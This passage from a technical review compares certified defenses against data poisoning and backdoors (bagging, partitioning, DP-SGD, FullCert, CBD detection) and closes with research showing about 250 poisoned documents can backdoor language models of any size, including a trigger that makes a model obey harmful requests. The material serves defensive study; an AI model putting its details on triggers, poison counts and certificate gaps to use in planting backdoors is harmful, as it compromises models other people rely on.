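where d is the number of pixels and the brackets mean rounding down. An MNIST example has 784 pixels and one label. Covering one poisoned example therefore takes a certificate for 785 entries, and covering 50 takes one for 39,250.

At this noise level, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models could not certify robustness to a single replaced example. The likelihood-ratio test from Wang and colleagues' proof gives F = 9 for such a vote, and 9/785 rounds down to zero examples. Certifying one replaced example would require fewer than about one model in 10¹¹⁷ to disagree.

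The conversion suits an attacker who replaces whole examples, the attack bagging is designed to withstand, but it understates the robustness of a method built for small changes. An attacker who turns on one pixel and changes the label alters two entries per example, so a certificate for nine entries covers four such examples, even though it converts to zero whole examples.

A fairer conversion would still leave the noise method's score at zero for 50 poisoned examples, because the method would need F = 50 even if each example had only one altered entry. Bagging's advantage at that point is therefore real, and it comes from training each model on a bag of only 50 examples. About 82% of those bags contain no poisoned example, so a correct label needs only about 68% of the vote. The noise method trains every model on all 50 poisoned examples.

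The Gaussian certificate has the same problem with replaced images. Replacing one MNIST image can change it by up to √784 = 28 in ℓ2 norm, but 1,000 models at σ = 0.5 can certify a distance of at most 1.23.

### Private training against partitioning

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* compares partitioning with DP-SGD, the private training method that limits each example's influence on every step. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and every model started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The main DP-SGD runs made eight passes through the data in batches of about 128, with noise three times the limit on one example's influence. The partitioning runs used 100 parts for CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 for MNIST.

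At these settings, the paper finds that the randomness in each training step behaves much like plain Gaussian noise. That makes the certificate easy to approximate by hand. If each step includes an example with probability γ, training takes T steps and σ is the noise relative to the influence limit, the certificate covers R added or removed examples when

R < (σ/(2γ√T)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For CIFAR-10, γ is 0.00256 and T is 3,125. With two classes and 99% of the vote for A, the certificate covers about 48 examples. Partitioning with 100 parts also covers 48 under the paper's theorem, so neither method has an obvious advantage until one looks at the votes. Training longer weakens the private certificate because each pass gives a poisoned example more chances to influence the model. With 15 passes and the same votes, it would cover about 35 examples.

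The paper reports higher certified accuracy than an earlier analysis of DP-SGD, *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023), and identifies a mistake in that analysis. DP-SGD limits each example's influence on a step to 1, in suitable units. The earlier proof applied the same limit to any group of r examples, although their combined influence can reach r, so its certificates were too large.

The 2026 paper corrects the proof by dividing the noise level by r, the number of poisoned examples. With 50 poisoned examples, the effective noise falls from 3 to 0.06. The corrected certificate is valid but very conservative, because it treats a batch containing any of the 50 as if it contained them all. On CIFAR-10, a batch contains only 0.13 of them on average. The paper's own method instead calculates the probability of each possible number of poisoned examples in a batch.

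The paper's joint certificates also cover changes to the test image, which the defender perturbs with Gaussian noise. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for the CIFAR-10 settings above, again with two classes and 99% of the vote for A.

| Change to the test image | Examples covered, DP-SGD | Examples covered, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48 | 48 |
| equal to the noise level | 44 | 42 |
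| twice the noise level | 24 | 16 |

A moderate change to the test image weakens the certificate only slightly if the votes stay the same, but the noise on that image makes them likely to change. Estimating the votes with DP-SGD also takes a lot of computation, since the defender must train many models on the whole dataset, whereas partitioning trains 100 models on a hundredth of the data each.

A further MNIST experiment limits both the number of altered training images and the size of each change. It adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to the images before DP-SGD training, which makes it possible for the noise to hide a small change. According to the paper, this multiplies the privacy profile by

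2Φ(δ/(2σ)) − 1,

where δ is the size of the change. For δ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.20, so the attack reveals much less.

The proof compares the noisy versions of all the altered images at once, so δ has to be the combined norm of the changes, although the paper's description suggests a limit on each image. If the attacker changes 100 images by 0.1 each, the combined norm is 1, the factor is 0.99 and the noise gives almost no extra protection.

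### Bounds on the trained model, and certified detection

FullCert, a 2024 method by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, propagates bounds through every step of training instead of using votes. The defender starts with a range for each training value the attacker could alter, and calculates the range of weights the model could have after each step. If every model within the final ranges gives the test input the same label, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

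The ranges can grow much faster than the true uncertainty. Suppose a model has one weight w, trained to match a number x that the attacker can set anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Each step moves w a tenth of the way towards x. However the attacker varies x, the possible values of w span at most 0.2. But the simplest calculation treats the two appearances of w in the update, w − 0.1(w − x), as unrelated, so after 50 steps it gives a range more than 23 wide. Better methods track such relationships, but that becomes harder with millions of weights and thousands of steps.

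*CBD* (2023) instead certifies that a defender will detect the backdoor. It scores a model by how strongly one label dominates its predictions on noisy inputs, then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set the alarm threshold from the scores of clean models. The detector is guaranteed to flag a backdoored model if the trigger is small and still works when noise is added.

| Dataset | Backdoored models detected | Detection guaranteed | Clean models wrongly flagged |
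|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These results are for random patterns with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.75. With colour values between 0 and 1, changing a single pixel from black to white has a norm of √3, or about 1.73. So the guarantee, like the Gaussian certificate, is weak against high-contrast triggers, although it does not depend on how many examples the attacker poisoned.

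### Patches and blended patterns

A typical visible trigger changes a few pixels by a large amount. Counting examples suits this attack, because each poisoned example counts once whether its patch is bright or faint. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) tests bagging on images with a 2-by-2 white patch in the corner. It compares networks trained from scratch with a simple classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. The last two columns give the number of poisoned examples the certificate covers, averaged over correctly labelled test images.

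| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy with CLIP | Covered from scratch | Covered with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 10 | 55.9% | 97.9% | 5.0 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 56.6% | 90.7% | 20.3 | 357.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 7.2% | 62.9% | 0.06 | 19.4 |

The patch on the test image made almost no difference, because a patch that small rarely changes a model's prediction when the model was trained on clean data. On CIFAR-10 with CLIP, the average without the patch was 359.0. As with Weber and colleagues' fine-tuning, the large gains depend on a clean starting network, but CLIP's training images came from the public internet.

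A backdoor attacker must use one poisoned dataset against many test images. Certified accuracy usually assumes that the attacker can choose the worst poisoned dataset separately for each image. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how many predictions a single poisoned dataset could change at once. This can certify more predictions and describes a backdoor attack better.

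Even so, heavy poisoning exceeds these limits. Gu and colleagues' attack still worked when marked images made up 10% of MNIST, or about 6,000 images. A partition certificate with k parts can cover at most k/2 inserted images, so covering 6,000 would take at least 12,000 parts of about five images each.

Some attackers instead blend a faint pattern into the whole image. Even a faint pattern can exceed a limit on the trigger's norm, because small changes to many pixels add up. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 5% of the brightness range gives a norm of 0.05 × 28 = 1.4. This exceeds the largest norm that can be certified with 1,000 models at σ = 0.5, even for one poisoned image.

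If a trigger with Weber and colleagues' usual norm of 0.1 were spread evenly over an MNIST image, it would change each pixel by less than one of the 255 brightness levels. On a colour image from CIFAR-10, it would change each value by less than half a level, so rounding to whole levels would erase it. A blended trigger therefore needs a larger norm, or must leave many pixels unchanged, to survive in an ordinary image file.

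The Gaussian certificate is better only for very faint triggers in many images. Levine and Feizi's 3,000-part classifier covers 254 altered training images for half the MNIST test set. At σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models covers more than 254 images only if the trigger's norm is below about 0.077. A single-pixel trigger below that norm changes the pixel by less than 20 brightness levels.

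### Poisoned documents in language models

For language models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter much more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, mostly about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

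Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 poisoned documents in their training data, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

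The experiments on the gibberish backdoor did not test whether it would survive the safety training companies give a model before release. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language gradually weakened with further training on clean text.

The finding is a reason to prefer certificates that count examples over those that limit the size of changes, because the attacker inserts whole documents, which have no clean originals to compare them with. To cover 250 insertions, partitioning needs at least 500 parts and a unanimous vote. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so each part would contain 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original. If the number of documents needed for an attack stays constant, the parts can grow with the dataset, and the certificate reduces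 accuracy less.

But an attacker may be able to insert far more documents than the attack needs. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone editing Wikipedia could control 0.27% of a common pretraining dataset. In 260 billion tokens, that would be about 420,000 documents of the length they used. A certificate that covered them all would need at least 840,000 parts, each with only about 310,000 tokens.

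A language model also generates text instead of choosing from a short list of labels. The models could vote on each token in turn, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. The certificate for a whole answer would then be only as strong as the one for the token with the smallest vote margin.
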